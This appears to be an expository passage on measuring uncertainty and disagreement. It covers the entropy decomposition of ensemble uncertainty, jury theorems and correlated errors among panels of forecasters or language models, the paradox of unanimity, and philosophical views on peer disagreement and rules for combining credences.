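When members give probabilities, machine-learning researchers usually measure uncertainty by *entropy* instead of variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, an event with a 99% chance has about 0.08 bits, and an event that is certain to happen has none.

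Entropy splits in two much as variance does. Let *p* stand for one member's probability of each outcome and *q* for the ensemble's average probability of that outcome. The distance of the member from the average, known as *relative entropy*, is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over the outcomes. The logarithm separates into log₂ *p* − log₂ *q*. The first part adds up to minus the member's own entropy. The second part, averaged over all members, becomes the entropy of *q*, since the members' probabilities average to *q*. The members' average distance is therefore the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members, or:

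entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Disagreement in this sense is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. For example, two members that both give 0.5 have the same average as two that give 0.99 and 0.01. Since that average is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit for either pair. In the first pair, all of it is the members' own average uncertainty, while in the second, that accounts for only 0.08 bits and disagreement accounts for the other 0.92.

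*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement term as the information an outcome carries about which member it came from. If someone secretly picked one of the two opposed members and drew an outcome using that member's probabilities, a "yes" would almost reveal which one was picked, whereas with the identical pair it would reveal nothing.

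They also show that small ensembles can't produce every combination of member uncertainty and disagreement. If four members are certain of "no" and a fifth gives "yes" a 10% chance, the average is 2%. Its total entropy of 0.14 bits splits into 0.09 for the members' own uncertainty and 0.05 for disagreement, which is the most disagreement five members can have at that average. With fifty members, one could be certain of "yes" and the rest certain of "no", which gives the same average but makes all 0.14 bits disagreement. So when a small ensemble is confident, most of its remaining uncertainty is counted as the members' own, whatever its cause.

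Another objection is that the disagreement term isn't largest under complete ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites this problem among its reasons for using variance instead. Members spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 have a disagreement of only 0.28 bits, compared with 0.92 for the two opposed members. But their variance is also lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.240, so switching to variance doesn't remove this difficulty.

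### Is disagreement the same as ignorance?

Many researchers call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty. They reason from Bayesian statistics, in which someone who doesn't know which of many models is true can give each a degree of belief and shift belief towards the models that fit the data. If the members of an ensemble are random draws from those beliefs, their disagreement estimates how much learning the true model would reduce entropy on average. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that this part of the uncertainty is reducible, because more data narrow the beliefs and reduce the disagreement.

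McAfee and Barnes explain why separately trained networks might resemble such draws. Training with the usual penalty on large weights amounts to climbing towards a peak in the distribution of beliefs, and networks with different random starting points may reach different peaks. They acknowledge that the resemblance is imperfect, because training more networks doesn't turn a collection of peaks into a fair sample of the beliefs.

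Data don't always reduce the disagreement term, even for a perfect reasoner. Young shows this with an example that works for two coins. You and a friend each toss a coin without looking, and a referee announces only whether the results match. Before the announcement, learning your friend's result wouldn't help you predict yours, so your 1 bit of uncertainty counts entirely as chance. After it, you are still uncertain by 1 bit, but all of that now counts as ignorance because you could work out your result from your friend's.

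Young mainly challenges the assumption that trained networks behave like draws from beliefs. In a noisier version of the hidden coin example from the first section, each observation of the coin is right 90% of the time, and the training data contain no information about the coin. A perfect reasoner's ignorance is then worth 0.53 bits. Draws from the right beliefs would split evenly between 90% and 10%, so they would disagree by exactly that amount. Training instead pushes every network in an ensemble to 50%, the answer that minimises its expected penalty. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

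The second part of the argument concerns models with more adjustable weights than training examples, the situation closest to an ordinary deep ensemble. Suppose a linear model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3. Training changes a weight only if the change affects the error on that example. The second input is 0, so *w*₂ doesn't affect the error, and training moves *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ at its random starting value.

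For the inputs (1, 2), each member predicts 3 + 2*w*₂, where *w*₂ is the value left over from that member's starting weights. If the engineer drew the starting weights with variance α², the predictions have variance 4α². With more weights and examples, the variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the new input vector that lies outside the span of the training inputs.

A Bayesian whose prior for the true *w*₂ had variance τ² would give the answer a variance of 4τ². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and nobody chose α, a training setting, to express a belief. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundred times too small. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 examples, and found that their variance typically matched the formula to within 2% over a wide range of α.

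The lower bound on error from the start of this section still holds. If a large α scatters the members' answers widely, those answers are wrong on average by at least the size of the spread. The spread then describes these particular members, and it can be much larger than the uncertainty the data leave.

In the linear case, both variances in the formula grow with the uncovered part of the question, so the spread still ranks questions correctly from most to least uncertain, and only its scale is wrong. However, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, show that this relationship can fail in more realistic models. They study simplified neural networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, and prove that averaging infinitely many of them gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The spread therefore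 measures the expected change in a member's answer if the network were much larger. This is proportional to the Bayesian variance when the untrained layers produce normally distributed values, but the two differed substantially with a type of unit common in real networks.

Size alone may also make larger networks disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proves that if each member of an ensemble is itself an average of models, disagreement between members falls to zero as the number of models in each grows. He suggests that a large network may do this kind of averaging internally.

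Defenders of disagreement reply that the ensembles can be repaired. As Young acknowledges, Ian Osband and colleagues showed in 2018 that members can become proper Bayesian draws if engineers take the starting weights from their prior beliefs and anchor the training to them. The criticism then applies to the usual way of building ensembles, not to every way. Defenders also reply that few researchers literally believe more data of the same kind will remove all epistemic uncertainty. Young answers that the researchers' software often works as if it would, for instance by requesting more ordinary training examples when disagreement is high. Those examples waste money if the missing knowledge lies elsewhere.

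Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) raise a separate problem in *Position*. The disagreement term leaves out any bias the members share. Suppose a trick coin lands heads 95% of the time, but every member of an ensemble predicts 50% because of the same faulty data. The split attributes the full 1 bit of uncertainty to chance and none to ignorance, although the coin's randomness is only 0.29 bits.

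*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that disagreement can still be trustworthy for particular predictions if the predictor is *epistemically calibrated*, which roughly means that among all cases with the same stated average and spread, the true probabilities have that average and spread. An ordinary record of outcomes isn't enough to check this. Suppose it rains on half of the days with an average forecast of 50%. Each of those days may have had a 50% chance of rain, or half may have had a 99% chance and half a 1% chance, and one outcome per day isn't enough to tell which.

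## What a panel's agreement proves when its members share faults

The spread of an ensemble's answers sets a lower bound on its members' average error, but people who consult a panel usually want to know whether its majority is right. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic reason for optimism. It applies when a panel decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, every member has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the panel grows (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties).

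The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares a panel's members to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share that are correct approaches *p*, the chance that any one toss is correct, so a long series almost always has a correct majority. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a panel of 3, 85% in a panel of 25, and 98% in a panel of 101. If *p* is below one half, the majority of a large panel is almost certainly wrong.

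Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops one juror's vote from influencing another's, but all the jurors have heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead most of them at once. One possible fix is to require independence only among cases with the same evidence. Once you know what the witnesses said, learning that one juror is wrong may not help you predict whether another is. But the first condition, competence, then has to hold for each kind of evidence separately, and jurors who hear a convincing liar are probably wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

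Suppose the evidence is fair in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the rest, and each juror is right 70% of the time when it is fair but only 30% when it is misleading. A single juror is right in 66% of all cases and a jury of three in 73%. A huge jury gets every fair case right and every misleading case wrong, so it can't do better than 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem of this more modest kind, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

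### Dissent in a good panel

Even when both of Condorcet's conditions hold, a bigger panel is more likely to be visibly divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often someone who sees only the votes will see a split, defined as at least two votes on each side. A lone dissenter doesn't count, since one member's mistake could explain the disagreement.

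If a panel has 20 independent members who are each right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right on 12% of questions, and exactly one will be wrong on another 27%. Two or more will be wrong on the remaining 61% or so, and the panel nearly always splits on these. But its majority is right on more than 99.999% of all questions. A user who distrusted every split panel would therefore reject most of its answers, nearly all of them correct.

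A narrow vote deserves less confidence. With 14 members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes. If the vote is 8 to 6, the chance falls to 84.5%. By the margin formula from the section on the precogs, such a vote justifies no more confidence than two members who agree. Votes this close occur on about 15% of questions.

As a panel grows, the chance of a split and the chance of a correct majority both approach 100%. Sasahara and colleagues find that which of them gets there faster depends on whether the members' accuracy is above or below 0.8. To see why, look at how quickly the exceptions disappear:

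- A large panel avoids a split almost only when all or all but one of its members are right. Each extra member multiplies the chance of this by roughly *p*.
- The majority fails when at least half the members are wrong. Any particular half-and-half division of *k* members has probability (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*k*/2), and there are nearly 2^*k* such divisions. Each extra member therefore multiplies the chance of failure by roughly 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

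The two factors are equal when *p* = 4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.8. At an accuracy of 0.9 they are 0.9 and 0.6, so wrong majorities disappear faster than near-unanimous votes. At 0.7 they are 0.7 and 0.92, so near-unanimous votes disappear faster. A large enough panel is therefore more likely to be split than to be right when accuracy is below 0.8, but this never happens at 0.8 or above. It first happens with 6 members at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 members at 0.7 and 32 members at 0.75.

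A panel can be both split and right, and with 14 members at an accuracy of 0.7 it is both on 89% of questions. Adding members also makes the majority more accurate on either side of the boundary, so the boundary isn't a limit on when to trust a panel. Average accuracy alone doesn't determine which side a real panel is on. If accuracy is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but a panel of 14 has a correct majority more often (76%) than it splits (73%).

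We also can't tell which side is right from how often members split. Members who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as members who are right 70% of the time, because swapping right and wrong leaves the pattern of votes unchanged.

### The effective number of votes

When members' errors are correlated, a panel carries less information than its size suggests. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters that would carry as much. For *k* members whose errors have an average pairwise correlation *r*:

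effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from averaging, which leaves (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance of a single error, or 1/*k* if the errors are independent. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would do equally well. It equals *k* with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. As *k* grows with *r* fixed, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. In the previous section's example, the shared error accounted for 9 of the 25 units of variance, so *r* is 0.36. Ten of those forecasts are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to fewer than 2.8.

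*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to nine language models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

This ceiling exists only if the average correlation stays the same as the panel grows. Suppose each member's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of two neighbours and none with anyone else's. The panel is then worth *k*/2 votes at any size, so doubling it still doubles the information. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) simulated voters who copy or oppose the people they meet, along with a few leaders who never change their minds. Networks with a few highly connected hubs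 produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which most contacts were local.

The correlation between members' errors can also be negative, when they tend to make their mistakes on different questions. Three members with a correlation of −0.25 are worth six independent votes.

But an effective number calculated for averages can be misleading for majorities. Braha and de Aguiar credit Serguei Kaniovski with showing that panels with the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which correlation helps. All three members of a panel are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. Each member is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.52, so the formula gives only 1.5 effective votes. Yet the majority is right on 80% of questions, compared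 with 78.4% for three independent members. The panel gains because many of its errors fall on questions where two wrong votes would already have been enough to lose, so the third does no extra harm. However, all three are wrong on 20% of questions, compared with 2.7% under independence.

### Failing together

Pairwise correlations between predictors' errors don't determine how often all members of a panel are wrong at once, even when every pair is independent. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with three predictors that are each wrong half the time. The table shows two ways to arrange their errors over four equally common kinds of question.

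| Kind of question | Wrong members of the first panel | Wrong members of the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both panels, each member is wrong on two kinds of question out of four, and any two members are wrong together on one out of four. Two independent members would be wrong together equally often, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three members of the first panel are never all wrong at once, while those of the second are all wrong a quarter of the time. Three fully independent members would all be wrong on one question in eight. Someone who compared the members only two at a time could not tell these three cases apart.

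The co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any rule whose final answer is always one of the members' answers. The rule must be wrong on those questions, so it is right on at most 1 − β of all questions. It reaches that limit only if it picks a correct answer whenever at least one member gives one.

The proof covers majority votes, weighted votes and systems that send each question to the member that seems best qualified. It doesn't cover rules that sometimes reverse a unanimous answer, or averages, since forecasts of 18 and 22 degrees can both be wrong when their average of 20 is right. Chen notes that the ceiling is an old result about combining classifiers, and uses it to work out in advance whether a selection system could be worth using. Such a system can beat the best single member by at most the share of questions that member gets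 wrong, minus β.

The two radiologists from the previous section disagreed on 12% of scans and were both wrong on another 20%. If each was right on half of the disputed scans, each was right on 74% of all scans, and always choosing the correct reading when they disagreed would raise that to 80%. If one radiologist was right on all the disputed scans, that radiologist was already right on 80% of all scans, and no way of choosing between the two could do better.

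But a low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee that the majority will usually be right. In the table, the first panel always has at least one correct member, but its majority is wrong on three of the four kinds of question, while the second panel's is wrong on only one. The first panel would be more useful to somebody who could recognise a correct answer on seeing it, but somebody who could only count votes would do much better with the second.

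Analysts sometimes estimate the co-failure rate by assuming that a single normally distributed factor, such as difficulty, drives all the correlation. Chen shows how this estimate can be wrong. Suppose every member fails on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently 20% of the time on the rest. All members of a three-member panel then fail together on 5.8% of questions, and all members of a hundred-member panel on 5%. The single-factor model, fitted to the errors of pairs, predicts that this rate will fall towards zero as the panel grows. Language models do fail together more often than the single-factor model predicts, as a later section reports.

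It is safer to count joint failures directly on questions with known answers. That takes many questions if such failures are rare. After 300 questions with no joint failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

### When more agreement is weaker evidence

A small chance of a shared fault can also make a unanimous vote less convincing as more members join it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect, which other writers call the paradox of unanimity.

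Take the precogs again, each with 10% false alarms and 10% misses. If their errors are independent, three accusations multiply the odds of guilt by 729. Now add a 1% chance that a fault makes every precog say yes, whether or not the suspect is guilty. For *n* precogs who all say yes, the likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.99 × 0.9^*n* + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1^*n* + 0.01)

For three precogs, this ratio is 0.7317 / 0.0110, or about 67. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, the vote now raises the probability to 6% instead of 42%.

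| Members | All say yes, errors independent | All say yes, 1% chance of the fault | All but one say yes, 1% chance of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 9 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 | 729 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 43 million |

The ratio falls between three members and ten because a larger panel is less likely to accuse a guilty person unanimously, but almost as likely to accuse an innocent one. With three or more members, the fault causes nearly every unanimous accusation of an innocent person, so about 1% of innocent people face one however large the panel is. Three members who are each right 90% of the time all recognise a guilty person 73% of the time, but ten do so only 35% of the time. With 50 members, a unanimous accusation would multiply the odds of guilt by just 1.5.

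The last column shows why a dissenting vote can strengthen a case. In this example the fault makes everyone say yes, so a single no proves that the fault is absent, and the other nine votes count in full. But the jump in the ratio, from 36 for a unanimous vote to 43 million for nine to one, depends heavily on the assumption that the fault never lets a member say no. If the fault instead makes each member say yes with a probability of 95%, a unanimous vote of ten gives a ratio of 59, and a vote of nine to one gives 123. The most convincing result from such a panel would be seven to three, at about 500.

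Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police identity parades. In the experiment they use, 48% of witnesses to a staged crime failed to pick out the culprit. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked someone anyway, which the researchers treat as a 13% chance of choosing any one of six people. They then suppose that 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is this badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

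The researchers also connect the effect to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges condemned. In their model, a vote with some dissent is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one, so the rule makes sense. But the model borrows its error rates from modern juries and treats the judges as independent although they talked to each other, so it shows only that the rule could have had a statistical benefit. The Talmud instead explains the rule by the court's duty to postpone sentence to the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

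The paradox weakens if faulty evidence still carries some information. In another of their examples, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy. Each test is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots contain an additive that usually makes the test indicate Britain wherever the pot was made. As results indicating Britain accumulate without exception, confidence in a British origin peaks after the fifth and then falls towards 50%. But if the test were only less accurate on pots with the additive, confidence would dip and then rise towards certainty.

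When a shared fault limits the evidence, reducing the fault helps more than adding votes. Cryptographic software checks whether a number is prime by repeating a test that lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of a false pass should be at most one in 2^128. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it passes every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month, which is more than 2^80 times the risk the designers calculated. Error-correcting memory can reduce this risk, whereas extra rounds can't.

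### When missing dissent is a warning

Three members who are each right 90% of the time usually agree, so their unanimity is unsurprising. A hundred such members would all agree only about once in 38,000 questions if their errors were independent. When they do all agree, the question was probably much easier than usual or something influenced them all. Unanimity is therefore most suspicious when the panel is large and the question is one that members of this kind often get wrong.

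A panel's voting record gives better evidence of shared faults than a single vote does. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a panel splits with how often an independent panel of the same accuracy would, and they call a shortfall a *dissent deficit*. In their simulations of panels with 14 members, each with an accuracy of 0.7, independent panels split on 95% of questions and strongly correlated ones on only 63%. The correlated panels were also unanimously wrong about once in 66 questions, compared with once in 20 million for independent panels.

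When a panel disagrees less often than expected of independent members, its members may share errors. Easy questions also reduce disagreement, and differences in the members' accuracy can too, so both need ruling out first. Members can also have correlated errors without disagreeing less often. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of four with positively correlated errors that splits on 40% of questions, when independent members with the same accuracy would split on only 26%.

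Even when a panel's members share faults, their unanimous answers are usually more likely to be right than their divided ones. In Kohli's panel of nine models, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time and divided ones 63.1%. But unanimity did not make an answer almost certain. The unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, while those of independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

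Agreement can also be weak evidence because the members would have given the same answer even if it were wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which could mislead a majority (the capital is Harrisburg). They also consider a claim that 80% of people would accept if it were true and 70% would accept if it were false. Each yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 8/7, but each no multiplies them by 2/3. One no therefore outweighs three yes votes, and even ten yes votes without dissent multiply the odds by less than four.

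McCoy and Prelec try to find out what people would have said anyway by asking each person to predict how the others will vote. In its simplest form, their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can often guess that most others will say yes to Philadelphia, so "no" can win with a minority of the votes. But the method can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the members wrongly say yes, "yes" is at least as popular as anyone predicted, so the method picks it.

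## What one predictor should conclude when an equal disagrees

Someone reading three weather forecasts can treat them all alike, but the forecaster who issued one of them has studied the data, arrived at 20 degrees and found the reasoning convincing. If an equally good forecaster predicts 25 degrees, should the first one change the forecast?

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging the evidence. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives an example in which you and four friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is tired tonight or more confident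 than usual. Christensen concludes that you should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal *credence* (degree of belief, expressed as a probability).

Suppose you and a friend each calculate a bill correctly 99% of the time, and your errors are independent. You are right and your friend is wrong on 0.99% of bills, the reverse is true on another 0.99%, and you are both wrong on 0.01%. If your answers differ, one of these three cases must have occurred, so the chance that you are right drops from 99% to just under 50%.

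On the *conciliatory* view of disagreement, you should move a good way towards a peer's opinion when you learn that the peer disagrees with you. Adam Elga's version, the *equal weight view*, gives the peer's judgment exactly as much weight as your own.

### Who made the mistake?

If you calculate that each share is $43 and your friend gets $45, Christensen holds that the disagreement is as much evidence of a mistake on your part as on hers. Similarly, if your watch shows 4:10 and her identical watch shows 4:20, hers may be fast or yours may be slow, and yours is no more likely to be right because you are the one wearing it.

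A watch has no reasons for the time it shows, so he adds a case about two meteorologists. They trained together, have equally good records and are about to study the same data. Beforehand, both would say that if one of them ends up with a 55% chance of rain and the other with 45%, neither is more likely to be wrong. Then this happens. The first meteorologist now has a convincing argument for 55%, but could have predicted that too, since people who have made a mistake usually find their own argument convincing. Having the argument is therefore no evidence about which of them went wrong.

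Christensen proposes that you should judge who is more likely to have erred without relying on the reasoning in dispute. You can still keep your answer in some cases, such as when your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You have checked your answer against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she almost certainly hasn't checked hers.

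However, being nearly certain beforehand isn't enough. In another of his examples, a lottery has a million tickets, and each ticket's number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and find that it lost, as you expected. She adds them up and finds that it won. Suppose each of you gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. Either the ticket won, which had a one-in-a-million chance, and you made a one-in-a-hundred mistake, or it lost and she made a one-in-a-hundred mistake, which then had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the winning number. These explanations are equally likely, so you should now think there is about a 50% chance that she won.

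### When the original reasoning still counts

Thomas Kelly has defended two views that give less weight to the peer. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argues that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement alone does not make it less rational to keep your view. This is often called the *right-reasons* view, because it holds that what you ought to believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the weather data support 55%, one meteorologist read them correctly and the other did not. The two may have identical track records, but they differ in a way that matters on this occasion, and Kelly asks why the one who was right should ignore that.

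The right-reasons view would also spare people from giving up every controversial opinion. Christensen quotes Peter van Inwagen, who says that philosophers must sometimes be justified in holding a thesis that equally qualified philosophers reject, since otherwise they could hardly accept any. But each meteorologist believes the other misread the data. The view may be correct about whose belief fits the evidence, but it is hard to use as advice, because the person who most needs to change an answer can't tell that they need to.

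Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defends a more moderate position, the *total evidence view*. On this view, a reasonable belief takes account of both the data and what competent people concluded from the data (*higher-order evidence*). Suppose the data support a 20% chance of rain, and one peer says 20% and the other 80%. Averaging would put both at 50%. Kelly's view implies that they should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%, because the data still support 20%. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the data.

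Now suppose both peers misread the data and said 80%. Averaging leaves them both at 80%, but their agreement doesn't make that number reasonable. The total evidence view avoids this result. But again, neither peer could apply it without first finding the mistake, and an outsider who sees only the two numbers can't apply it at all. It is most useful to people who have time to recheck the data, as the diners could with a calculator.

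A third argument against conciliation is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, so both peers may be right to keep their views. Christensen tests this with an example of two doctors who have a gravely ill patient. One gives 65% credence to the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other gives 65% to the one that fits the test results slightly better. If the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, its supporter can hardly say, "Your opinion is just as well supported as mine, but I'm going ahead with the painful treatment." In a later interview with 3:16, Christensen said he had changed his mind and now thinks that whether evidence permits several rational responses is largely separate from whether people should conciliate.

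### Disagreement about disagreement

Many able philosophers reject conciliation, so anyone who follows it seems bound to lose confidence in it. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagines Connie, who is 99% sure that conciliation is correct, and her peer Steadman, who is equally sure that people should stand firm. They talk all day and still disagree, so Connie drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she shouldn't have moved, so she splits the difference between 50% and her original 99%, which gives about 75%. Since conciliation again looks likely, she has conceded too little, and the next adjustment takes her to about 62%.

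The adjustments do settle down. In a blog post, Matt Weiner worked out the case of someone who starts out certain of conciliation. If that person's credence in it is *c*, conciliation recommends 0.5 and standing firm recommends 1, so a stable credence must satisfy:

*c* = *c* × 0.5 + (1 − *c*) × 1

The solution is *c* = 2/3. Christensen still finds something incoherent in this, because the more likely Connie thinks conciliation is to be right, the less she is supposed to believe it.

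In 2010, Elga raised the more serious objection that a rule gives contradictory instructions if it sometimes requires you to abandon it for a rival. You would have to draw one conclusion about rain and also follow another rule that gives a different answer. Elga thought this refuted ordinary conciliatory views, and proposed that people should conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. Christensen replied that people arrive at such a rule by the same fallible reasoning they use on other philosophical questions, so they can't be entitled to complete certainty about it. Bryan Frances suggested following conciliation as a rule of thumb without believing that it is strictly true. But some philosophers who reject conciliation also deny that it is even close to the truth, so this weaker belief faces the same objection.

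Christensen himself replies that the objection would also rule out advice that almost nobody doubts. For example, someone who has thought about a complex question for ten minutes should become less confident on learning that many cleverer people have studied it at length and all reject their answer. Yet that advice would also count against itself if enough clever people rejected it. Only a rule of never listening to anyone avoids this problem. He concludes that taking evidence of your own errors seriously can conflict with keeping your beliefs in line with what you think the evidence supports. Both are sound ideals, but in some cases a person has to violate one of them. This conflict still gives the diner no better reason to trust $43 than $45.

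The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes a similar regress that needs no second person. A reasoner who allows for flaws in a method becomes slightly less confident in everything. The corrected method may also have flaws and so need another correction, and so on until hardly any beliefs are left. The corrections would be harmless if they added up to a small amount, but the post casts doubt on this because a single peer's disagreement can lower confidence in a belief to 50%.

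### Three ways to combine two probabilities

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that any rule satisfies the equal weight view if swapping the two people leaves the result unchanged, although people often take the view to mean averaging. Multiplying the odds is one such rule. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to odds of 9 and 0.25, whose product is 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. The square root of this product is the *geometric mean* of the odds, here 1.5, or a probability of 0.60.

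| Two forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of the odds | Product of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

The last row is another of Christensen's examples. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less sure after hearing a colleague agree, which seems wrong. Multiplying the odds raises the doctor's confidence to 99.9%, because it is unlikely that both made a mistake. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. Neither the average nor the geometric mean can produce it, since both always fall between the two forecasts.

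The rules make different assumptions about what the forecasters know. The average is correct if you think one of the two has the right probability and the other is mistaken, but you can't tell which. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have the same evidence but misjudge its strength by different amounts. Multiplying the odds assumes that they have entirely separate evidence and that both would have said 50% without it.

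This last assumption can go badly wrong. Two people who each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six have odds of 1:5, and multiplying them gives 1:25, or less than 4%. The mistake is to treat each person's starting point as evidence. Both people's odds already include the odds they shared at the start, which should count only once, so Easwaran and colleagues divide out the extra copy:

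combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / shared starting odds

For the die, this correctly gives 1:5 again. The combined result for forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 depends heavily on the two forecasters' prior probabilities.

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability for forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 |

If both forecasters started from 0.2, the second, still at 0.2, has learned nothing since, and the first forecaster's 0.9 should stand. If both started from 0.05, both have found evidence in favour, and together they should be more confident than either is alone. Almost any conclusion can therefore be right for the same two forecasts, and somebody who knows only the forecasts can't tell which one is.

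Methods of combining forecasts can also be tested on new evidence that every forecaster learns. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.2, and both then see a report that triples the odds. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.70 if they update first and 0.79 if they average first. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.82 in either order. Multiplying their odds gives 0.87 if they apply the report once to the combined forecast, but 0.95 if each applies it beforehand, because the product then counts the report twice.

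If people average their credences each time they meet a peer, the order of the meetings also affects the result. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.3 meets peers at 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging with the first and then the second gives 0.6, the reverse order gives 0.525, and averaging all three at once gives 0.533. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63 in any order. But if the peers have already talked to each other, multiplying counts their evidence twice. A person at 0.8 who meets two independent peers at 0.6 should move to 0.9. If those peers have already updated on each other's credences, so that both are now at 0.69, multiplying gives 0.95.

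Multiplying odds can give the wrong answer even when the predictors have separate evidence and the starting odds are right. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) borrows an example from Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins, and you see only the first while a friend sees only the second. Both land heads, so each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Once you hear each other's number, you can both work out that both coins are heads, since anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. All three rules in the first table leave you at 50%. The formula with the correct starting probability of 25% gets only to 75%, because it treats the two observations as independent even when the coins are not both heads, in which case one head would guarantee that the other coin was tails.

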